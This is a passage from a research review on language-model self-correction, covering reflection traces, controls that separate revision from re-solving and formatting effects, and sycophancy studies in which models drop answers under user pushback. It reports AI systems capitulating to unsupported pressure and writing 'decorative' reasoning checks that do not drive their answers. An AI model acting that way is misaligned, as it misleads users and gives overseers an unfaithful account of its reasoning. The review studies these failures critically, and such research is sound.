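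Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had a language model mark every line of a trace that gave a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection and labelled each step from one candidate to the next. For a trace about the Treaty of Tordesillas, the five labels would look like this:

| Change | Example | Kind of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 1494, then 1494 | Confirmatory |
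| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 1492, then 1492 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 1492, then 1494 | Corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 1492, then 1493 | Neither |
| Right to wrong | 1494, then 1492 | Neither |

*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a model correcting its answer to a word problem about a dragon. The model first answered 1,200, then subtracted the dragon's reach and got 200. The subtraction is corrective, while a later restatement of 200 is confirmatory.

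Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% includes both right answers kept and wrong answers repeated, so it isn't a failure rate. A good check should leave a right answer alone. The labels distinguish the two cases, which makes it possible to calculate a repair rate from the wrong answers alone. For two small models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, a wrong candidate was followed by a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

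The overall gain can also make reflection look less useful than it is. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, its average accuracy fell by only 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%. But 19.1% of the answers were wrong at that point, so finishing the traces removed about a fifth of the errors on balance. On MATH-500, the easiest set, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, so finishing the traces removed about half of the errors. Both fractions may be somewhat too high, because the program that detected candidates could stop a trace at a line that wasn't an answer.

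The method also misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model fixes a mistake halfway through its working, the method counts the fix as part of getting the first answer right.

Kang and colleagues cut traces after the first, second and later candidate answers, up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each set with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection. Adding more traces that corrected a wrong answer also didn't make the models correct their own wrong answers more often. The researchers suggest that traces with more reflection help because they contain several ways of solving the same problem.

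### What the checks consist of

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked at what models do when they check their work. They sorted the paragraphs of traces, mostly by DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, into 17 categories, four of which are kinds of reflection:

- looking for errors in the work so far (self-monitoring)
- asking what would have followed from a different choice (counterfactual thinking)
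- identifying why something went wrong (causal attribution)
- changing the approach in response (strategy regulation)

One trace shows how these can work together. The model calculated from a diagram's coordinates that a triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave 288 as the area of just one part of it. It attributed the mismatch to the coordinates, which were only for drawing and used a different scale, and started again. Such sequences were rare. Most reflection was self-monitoring, and in many traces the model restarted without a diagnosis. The exact frequencies are uncertain, because the model that labelled most of the paragraphs matched experts' labels less closely on the rarer kinds.

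DeepSeek-R1 often checked its answers after giving them, but these checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. These revisions were cosmetic, although they would appear as repairs in a count of correct answers. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct its answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to find the cause, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This produced a correct answer in 43 cases (69%).

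The models were therefore able to solve many of the problems they had failed. But the experiment had no comparison group that just tried again, so it can't show how much the guided reflection contributed. All 62 original answers were wrong, so it also can't show how often the same prompt would make a correct answer wrong. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) compared guided reflection with going back one sentence and continuing, on traces in which the model's confidence had dropped. Guided reflection led to a correct answer in 65.8% of the traces and going back did so in 35.4%, so some of the 43 repairs probably came from the second attempt itself.

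The pattern may be changing in newer models. Chen and colleagues repeated the coding on MiniMax-M2 and found more self-monitoring in its correct traces than in its incorrect ones, a difference they hadn't found in the earlier models. MiniMax-M2 still rarely identified the cause of an error.

### Whose error it appears to be

A model that leaves an error in place may be unable to fix it, or may be able to but not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by presenting the same error in two ways. In one condition, the model's own reply already begins with the error, for example "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1, and the model continues from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message. The gap between the two is the "blind spot":

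blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A blind spot of 100% means that the model never recovers from the error when it is in its own reply, and 0% means that it recovers equally often when the error is in the user's message. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces recovered from 91.6% of the errors in its own solutions to school mathematics problems and 88.9% of those in the user's message, which gives a blind spot of −3%. The ordinary version had a blind spot of 69%.

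Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui links this to the models' training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens.

The 64.5% comes from planted errors, so it isn't an estimate of how often models miss their own errors. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the models may not have known the right answer.

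The benchmark can't show whether "Wait" also makes models abandon right answers, because every item in it contains an error. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a similar cue on both right and wrong answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered mathematics problems and then answered them again after the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

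Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% after the second pass, which turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. But about two thirds of the 320,000 first answers were wrong, so the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and also changed about 23% of the right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a second pass would lower the accuracy of a model whose first answers were right much more than half the time.

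d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for changes of approach that models made without a cue, and found them in about 6% of traces. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of traces with such a change and 32.7% of those without. The gap shrinks from 18 points to about 8 when the comparison is between attempts at the same problem. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that reconsidering does harm, since a model may be more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly.

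### Whether the answer depends on the revised reasoning

A trace can contain a correction that doesn't affect the answer. The model's answer may have been determined before it wrote the correction, or the model may write a correct check and then not use it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activations partway through a reasoning trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes often predicted the answer long before the text indicated one. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90%.

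*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that came after a model had committed to an answer. The answer never changed during these steps, and 90.1% of them had almost no effect on its probability. The paper presents this as evidence against genuine checking, but a genuine check of a correct answer could produce the same results.

Boppana and colleagues also found evidence that some reconsideration is genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were about half as common per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. On a question about Python 3, the model first applied the rules of Python 2, then noted the difference, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text. Across models and datasets, however, neither change consistently came first.

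Even a consistent order wouldn't show that one caused the other. A causal test alters or removes a step and checks whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the steps before a self-check but left the check correct. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but at other times ignored it and gave a wrong one.

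Their score for a step s combines two such comparisons. Let y be the model's original answer, C the steps before s, and C′ and s′ versions with slightly altered numbers. Then

score = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures whether the answer needs the step when the earlier work is intact, and the second measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier work is faulty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps, which Zhao and colleagues call "decorative", were self-checks. When a model had ignored a correct check, adjusting its activations led it to the right answer up to 51% of the time.

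A simpler test is to delete one sentence at a time, as Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. On school mathematics problems, deleting a sentence changed the answer 87.5% of the time for o4-mini, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A low figure doesn't prove that the model didn't use its reasoning. The figure for Kimi-K2.5 was 1.4%, yet the model got 96% of the problems right when it wrote out steps and 2% when it didn't. If several sentences contain the same information, deleting one makes no difference, so a correction that the model states twice could look decorative.

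Models can also pass or fail such tests by solving the problem again. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, made this harder by altering a step, cutting the trace there and having the model continue from the error instead of answering in a new turn. They used only traces that had originally led to a correct answer. For Gemma-2-9B, altering a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, but in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic. A correction in the text is therefore more likely to matter on problems that are harder for the model.

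When the model still reached the right answer, it was hard to tell whether it had corrected the error or ignored it. The judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of these continuations as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the error had carried through to the answer. They classed many of the judge's "self-corrections" as cases where the model had ignored the error.

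## Separating revision from a fresh attempt, chance and formatting

A model that gets a question right on its second try may have found the fault in its first answer, or it may have started over and happened to get a different result.

Suppose a model gives the right date for the Treaty of Tordesillas in 40% of attempts. If it answers twice and we always keep the second answer, the expected accuracy is still 40%, because on average the second attempt turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. If a grader sends back only the wrong answers, the expected accuracy rises to 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.4), or 64%. The extra 24 points come from the grader knowing which answers to replace.

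The second answer may also score higher because the second prompt described the task more clearly, or because the grading program couldn't read the first answer.

### Early gains and their other explanations

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models write an answer, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds without outside feedback. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs scored about 20 points higher on average than outputs written in one step.

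That average combines very different scores. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 went from 92.9% correct to 93.1%. On dialogue, judges preferred its refined reply 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4% of the time, and the paper counts the difference as a gain of 49.2 points. Such a preference doesn't show whether the first reply had a fault or whether the revision fixed it. In mathematics, the models rarely found anything to fix. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good.

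Madaan and colleagues tested some other explanations for their gains. Asked to make programs run faster, ChatGPT succeeded on 23.9% without revision and 24.8% when it revised without feedback. Generic feedback, such as a request to improve efficiency, raised this to 26.0%, and specific feedback raised it to 27.5%. More than half of this small gain didn't depend on feedback that named a particular fault. In a separate comparison, people preferred one refined output to four fresh ones, so extra attempts can't explain all the gains.

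*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how the design of several earlier experiments had inflated their results. Some had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the help and fell to 41.8% without it. Using the correct answers this way forces the damage rate to zero, because the model never has to revise a right answer. *CRITIC* (2023), which has models check their answers with tools such as search engines, also reports a large gain in performance when models revise only their wrong answers.

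Unequal computing budgets were another problem. In a "debate", several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and revise their own. A debate with three copies and two rounds, which uses nine responses, scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems. Taking the most common answer among nine independent responses, without any criticism, scored 88.2%.

A weak first prompt can have the same effect. In one *Self-Refine* task, models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly state that all of them were required. The feedback did, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% without revision. Revising those texts lowered it to 75.1%.

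*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) found something similar on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 improved when a reliable checker criticised its answers, but the content of the criticism didn't matter. Having the checker pick a correct answer from several fresh ones worked just as well.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and proposed that a fair test of self-correction should start with the best answers the model could have given with the same information. A test is unfair if the model can search the web only while revising, because it could have searched before answering. Letting the model run its code before revising is fair, because it has to write the code before it can run it. By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no study showing that prompting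 alone made self-correction work on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training, and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those with answers that split into separately checkable parts.

Given later work, "cannot self-correct" is too strong a general claim. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested removed some of their errors after their first candidate answers. In *RealCritic* (2025), three ordinary models lost their gains over repeated rounds of criticism, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, kept most of its gains. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) still describes self-correction as limited without external feedback. Researchers have also begun to ask where gains come from, not only whether they occur.

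### Solving again or using the draft

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, studied systems in which one model writes a draft and another revises it. They measured accuracy under four conditions:

- x₁: The first model answers the question.
- x₂: The second model gets the question and the first model's draft, and revises it.
- x₃: The second model gets only the question and answers it directly.
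- x₄: The second model gets the question and the same revision prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft.

The empty draft has the format of an answer but no useful content. For a multiple-choice question, it gives two generic reasons and an arbitrary letter. For a programming problem, it is a valid Python function or program that does nothing.

The total gain then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

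The re-solving effect, x₃ − x₁, is what we would gain by giving the question to the second model instead. The scaffold effect, x₄ − x₃, comes from the revision prompt and the shape of the draft. The content effect, x₂ − x₄, comes from what the draft contains.

On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini wrote drafts with 33.3% accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash revised them to 87.4%. Gemini scored 89.9% when it answered the questions from scratch and 90.4% when it was given an empty draft to revise. The re-solving effect is 89.9 − 33.3 = +56.6 points, the scaffold effect is 90.4 − 89.9 = +0.5 and the content effect is 87.4 − 90.4 = −3.0. Gemini did slightly better when it never saw GPT-4o-mini's draft, so the total gain of 54.1 points is not evidence of successful revision. Compared with the empty draft, the real one changed the outcome on only 14 of the 198 questions, making four answers right and ten wrong, so its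 small negative effect could be chance.

The table adds the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and those with the two models' roles reversed.

| Task and direction | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, weak draft and strong reviser | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Code, weak draft and strong reviser | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |
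| GPQA, strong draft and weak reviser | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 |
| Code, strong draft and weak reviser | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |

On code, Gemini did much better with an empty program than with no draft, but a real draft by GPT-4o-mini reduced that gain. Ning and colleagues suggest that an empty program leads the reviser to complete a working submission, including code to read input and print output. A weak draft does this too, but it also ties the reviser to fragile choices that it might not have made by itself. In their other pair of models, the draft's content lowered scores more as difficulty increased, by 0.6 points on easy problems and 5.1 on hard ones.

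This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The prompt in x₄ also includes instructions to review the solution carefully and correct any errors, while the prompt in x₃ only includes an instruction to solve the problem. The +42.9 therefore combines the effects of the empty program and the different instructions.

Strong drafts from Gemini helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini, raising its accuracy on the GPQA questions from 34.3% to 57.6%. But the drafts alone were right 89.9% of the time, so users of this system would do better to keep them unrevised. Collaboration worked better for code, where the revised programs were right more often than those either model wrote directly.

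The +26.8 on GPQA may be slightly too high because the empty draft's arbitrary letter, which is usually wrong, may have misled GPT-4o-mini on some questions. Compared with answering alone, the gain from the strong drafts was 23.3 points.

When a model revises its own answers, x₁ and x₃ come from the same model with the same prompt, so the re-solving effect should be about zero on average. The effect still matters if only the wrong answers get a second attempt, as in the treaty example.

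### When a program can't read the first answer

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text. If a model reaches its token limit while reasoning about the treaty, before giving a date, the program marks the answer wrong. If the model then reviews its work and writes "1494", the program records a correction, although the model may already have had the right date.

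Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent effect of self-correction comes from such cases. They had models review and revise every answer, without telling them whether it was right, and split the change in accuracy as follows:

Δ total = Δ content + Δ recovery + Δ loss

The content part covers only questions where the program could read both answers. It is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Recovery is the share of questions where the program could read only the revision and the revision was right. Loss is the share where it could read only the first answer and that answer was right, counted as a negative number. Questions where it could read neither answer contribute nothing, since both answers count as wrong.

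Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Recovery accounted for 13.8 of those points and content for 0.7. In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable to the program, the formatting effect was usually larger than the content effect, by a median of 5.5 points.

Formatting can also make revision look harmful. In an early version of the experiment, some models copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in, and others used up their tokens reworking the problem. Under those prompts, revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. With repaired prompts, revision appeared to raise it by 8.0 points.

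A revision that turns an unreadable answer into a right one could still contain a real change of mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both answers and had the model add a final answer after each, allowing it to produce only an option letter or a number. The program could then read every answer. If formatting had caused the original gain, the gain should shrink towards the content part. They measured how much of the gap this closed:

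closure = 1 − |Δ constrained − Δ content| / |Δ total − Δ content|

For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, closing 67% of the gap. Among combinations with at least 8% unreadable first answers, the median share of the gap closed was 71%, with a range of 55% to 85%. The paper counts eight such combinations, but its results list only six. The gap closed completely in two others, but they had fewer unreadable answers.

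The 4B and 9B models still gained about five points on MMLU, so the test doesn't show that the remaining effect is zero. Some of that gain may be real revision, or the forced final answer may have acted as a small extra attempt, since the model had to generate something new.

Some changes in content were real, but many made answers worse. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the 4B model had a content gain of 3.0 points. The two smallest models (0.8B and 2B parameters) changed their answers more often, and the content effect was negative in five of their six tests. The comparison between small and larger models includes only four models, so a test that treats each model as one observation couldn't have reached significance, however large the difference.

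Chen and colleagues also warn about selection. A question counts towards the content part only if the program could read the revision, and the revision is part of what they are trying to measure, so the readable pairs may differ from the rest. The problem is worst for the two largest models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points without any net content gain, but the program couldn't read 22% to 49% of their first answers. Those tests had at most 200 questions each, and one stopped at 153 when free access to the model ended. The researchers also chose some of their rules for excluding data after seeing early results.

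The same problem can affect attempts to reproduce a published method. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. The prompt had improved GPT-3.5's results, but it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 89.5% to 85.5%. The model must put its answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. As a result, the program misread some answers, which contributed to the apparent loss.

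### Repeating the same kind of fault

If a model has understood a criticism, it should at least avoid the same fault in its next attempt. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested this by having eight models write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test or find existing trick questions that weren't already in it. The test uses trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

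Three language models judged the questions. After each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But among the 567 attempts that failed again, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before.

The 85.4% repeat rate needs a baseline because a few kinds of fault were very common. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that 74.7% of the faults would match if the second attempts failed at random in the same overall proportions, so models repeated their original fault only 10.7 points more often than chance. The result suggests that the criticism didn't steer models away from their original fault, but the 85.4% alone overstates their tendency to repeat that particular fault. The judges also agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa 0.54).

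The gain could also come from simply trying again, since only failed questions got another attempt and the share of valid questions couldn't fall. When the models wrote questions from scratch, they succeeded on 17.2% of first attempts, and the reported averages imply a success rate of about 13% on later ones, so another try is enough to explain the improvement. When they searched for existing questions, the success rate rose from 28.9% on first attempts to about 44% on later ones, which suggests that something besides repetition helped. But asking the models to replace the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as giving them keywords or step-by-step instructions, and only a written explanation of the failure did better on average.

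The model o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads. It noted that it mustn't copy the test, but wrongly reasoned that the riddle wasn't part of it. On its next attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification.

A model can correct a wrong answer without recognising that it is wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three models whether their wrong solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and separately asked them to fix any errors. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 43. So it corrected at least 28 solutions that it hadn't recognised as wrong when asked directly, probably by solving the problems again.

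Li's main result is an "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the other two rates. Li also ran no fresh-attempt control. A problem that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong is probably hard for it, so we would expect the model to fail often on a second attempt, whether or not it was revising.

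Hints about where the error was appeared to make models worse at correcting it. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight of 30, although according to the abstract the hints hurt all models. The hints were the models' own guesses, so a wrong guess could have directed them to a sound step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accurate hints do harm.

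### Controls for a study of revision

Suppose a model dates the treaty to 1492, and the user writes, "The date is wrong. Check when Spain and Portugal signed." To find out whether the criticism helped, a researcher needs to know how the model would have responded with less information.

| Control | What the model receives | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | Only the question, in a new conversation | Solving the problem again, or luck |
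| Empty draft | The question, a placeholder for the draft and a request to revise | Help from the instructions or the format |
| Same prompt without the criticism | The question, the real draft and the same request to revise | A second look at the draft |
| Irrelevant criticism | The same prompt with a criticism that doesn't apply, such as "The population figure for Lisbon is out of date" | A reaction to any objection |

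The first two controls come from the design by Ning and colleagues, and the others extend it to criticism. Comparing revisions made with and without a user's feedback, for instance, tests whether the feedback contributed anything. With all four, the difference between real criticism and a fresh attempt splits in the same way as before:

full − fresh = (empty − fresh) + (no criticism − empty) + (irrelevant − no criticism) + (full − irrelevant)

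Suppose, hypothetically, that accuracy is 40% with a fresh attempt, 43% with an empty draft, 45% without criticism, 50% with irrelevant criticism and 70% with the real criticism. The gain over a fresh attempt is 30 points. Of these, 20 depend on the content of the criticism, and the other 10 would have appeared with irrelevant criticism too.

An irrelevant criticism should match the real one in length and tone. It may make the answer worse, since a model might change a correct part to satisfy a complaint that makes no sense. Comparing the real criticism only to the irrelevant one would then overstate the real one's value, so researchers should also compare it to the same prompt without any criticism.

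Each condition needs the same number of attempts and similar token limits. If a revision method uses nine responses, researchers should compare it with a majority vote among nine fresh ones. They should also report how many first and revised answers the grading program could read. The test should include answers that were right from the start, so that researchers can measure how often revision makes them wrong (the damage rate).

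## Testing whether a changed answer lasts and rests on evidence

Controls can show that a criticism caused a model to change its answer, but the criticism may still have been a poor reason to change it. The obvious case is capitulation, in which a model gives up a right answer without new evidence, but a model can also correct a wrong answer for a poor reason. A model that corrects its date for the Treaty of Tordesillas from 1492 to 1494 only because the user typed "1494" might have accepted 1493 just as readily.

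### How often an objection changes an answer

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, a simulated user questions the answer without giving a reason, and the model confirms or changes it. Ten models of the time changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Models changed 23.5% of answers when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" but 57.3% when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?"

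Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell, because most first answers were right and a model that drops one wrong option can switch to another wrong one.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their judgments when asked to reconsider, and 15.5% to 34% when the user asserted the opposite. On average, these assertions made a right judgment wrong in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one right in 6.1%. In a yes-or-no task, that should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a drop of 6.3 points, so these rates are only approximate.

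The best evidence for newer models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). (Sycophancy is undue deference to the user.) Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without the user's objection, and calculated the difference in how often the answer changed. The table gives this difference in percentage points for four models on 240 short moral scenarios.

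| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer without stating a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A single flip rate therefore can't show which model is more easily swayed.

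These scenarios have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Both models had high flip rates, but Sonnet 4.6 was mostly correcting itself. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies without an objection, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections, and between 84.6% and 94.1% of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

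Flip rates also depend on how strongly the model favored its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model flips when the push toward the suggested answer is at least as large as the first answer's initial lead over it. A model may flip less because it started with a larger lead, so the study compares questions with similar leads.

A model can also withdraw its answer without giving a new one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, for one small model, counting withdrawn answers reversed the comparison between emotional and simple pushback.

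### The objection and the answer it contains

A user who writes "You're wrong, it was 1494" both objects and supplies an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from the answer string, which is any answer in the message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received different second messages about the same answers.

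| User's second message | Wrong answers made right (of 81) | Right answers made wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

After a bare objection, 15% of the wrong answers became right and 60% of the right ones became wrong. When the message stated the right answer without objecting, 70% of the wrong answers became right. Most of the 15 cases in which a right answer seemed to become wrong after a correct objection were marking errors. Stating a wrong answer turned more right answers wrong without an objection than with one, but the two messages also differed in other wording.

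Across models and datasets, objecting with the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing in every full-sized test that Tran kept. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B mostly copied the user's answer. On two datasets, 70% to 91% of their repaired answers repeated it exactly. Mistral-7B usually put the user's answer in a longer sentence, sometimes to reject it. The marking program could therefore count "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct when the right answer was Hopper.

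A model would write "1494" as the treaty's date whether it had good evidence for that date or accepted it blindly, so an exact copy doesn't show which happened.

Tran then tried to correct the 81 answers that were still wrong after the user asked again. Continuing to ask, up to the fifth turn, corrected two. Letting the model abstain corrected none, and the model abstained on 62% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the 81, depending on the phrasing.

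Starting a new chat also repaired none, but we would expect the same question to produce the same answer because the model always chose the most probable next token.

In two replications on four models, no message that lacked an answer reached a repair rate of 15% under the main marking method. All these tests required short answers from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. None prompted the models to reason through the question, which might have repaired more errors.

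Tran also inserted sentences retrieved from documents about each question. The best-matching sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while the best-matching sentence without the answer corrected 2% to 12%. Retrieved sentences without the answer also made 22% to 70% of right answers wrong. Text labeled as a reference therefore isn't necessarily useful evidence, but a model may still change its answer because of it.

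### Four measures of confidence

If a model has good reason to accept a correction, we might expect its confidence in the new answer to rise. Tran took four common measures of confidence from the same conversations. The table shows the average change in each measure after the second message, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Asks again | Objects with a wrong answer | Objects with the right answer |
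|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words or numbers | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Likelihood, the average probability of the answer's tokens | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Score from a probe of the model's hidden states | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

The measures disagreed because they responded to different parts of the conversation. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy rose. The likelihood of the answer seems to have risen because a repeated answer is easy to predict. The model rated its own answer lower mainly when the user contradicted it with a wrong answer.

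The probe gives each answer a score:

s = σ(v · h)

Here h is the average of the model's hidden states over the answer (after standardising), v is a list of weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Tran chose v to separate right from wrong first answers and then kept it fixed. The score s rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that survived when the user asked again, although it should have stayed low if it measured truth. It rose by 0.64 on wrong answers that became right after a correction. It appeared to track whether the model was sticking with an answer.

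However, Tran fitted the probe on the same questions it then scored. On Qwen2.5-7B, it perfectly separated correct first answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore started with very low scores, which almost any change in the hidden states could raise. This probably exaggerated the result, which at first seemed to hold for every model and dataset.

The rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B on questions left out of the fitting. Results for Llama-3-8B gave some support, with a rise of 0.20 after Tran removed repeated text from its answers. The result did not hold for four other models, where the change was close to zero, negative or inconsistent. Overfitting can explain why the result first looked general, but we don't know why it held for Qwen2.5-7B. Tran didn't alter the hidden states, so we also can't tell from the study whether they caused the model to keep its answer.

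### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero, but it can't accept a correction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured two rates:

unsupported yielding = (right first answers that pressure makes wrong) / (right first answers)

rational updating = (wrong first answers that evidence makes right) / (wrong first answers)

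These are a damage rate and a repair rate, each measured with a different message. In the pressure message, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The evidence message contains a reference note that supports the right answer. A third message presents the same note as the user's own view. The table shows average percentages over four datasets.

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's view |
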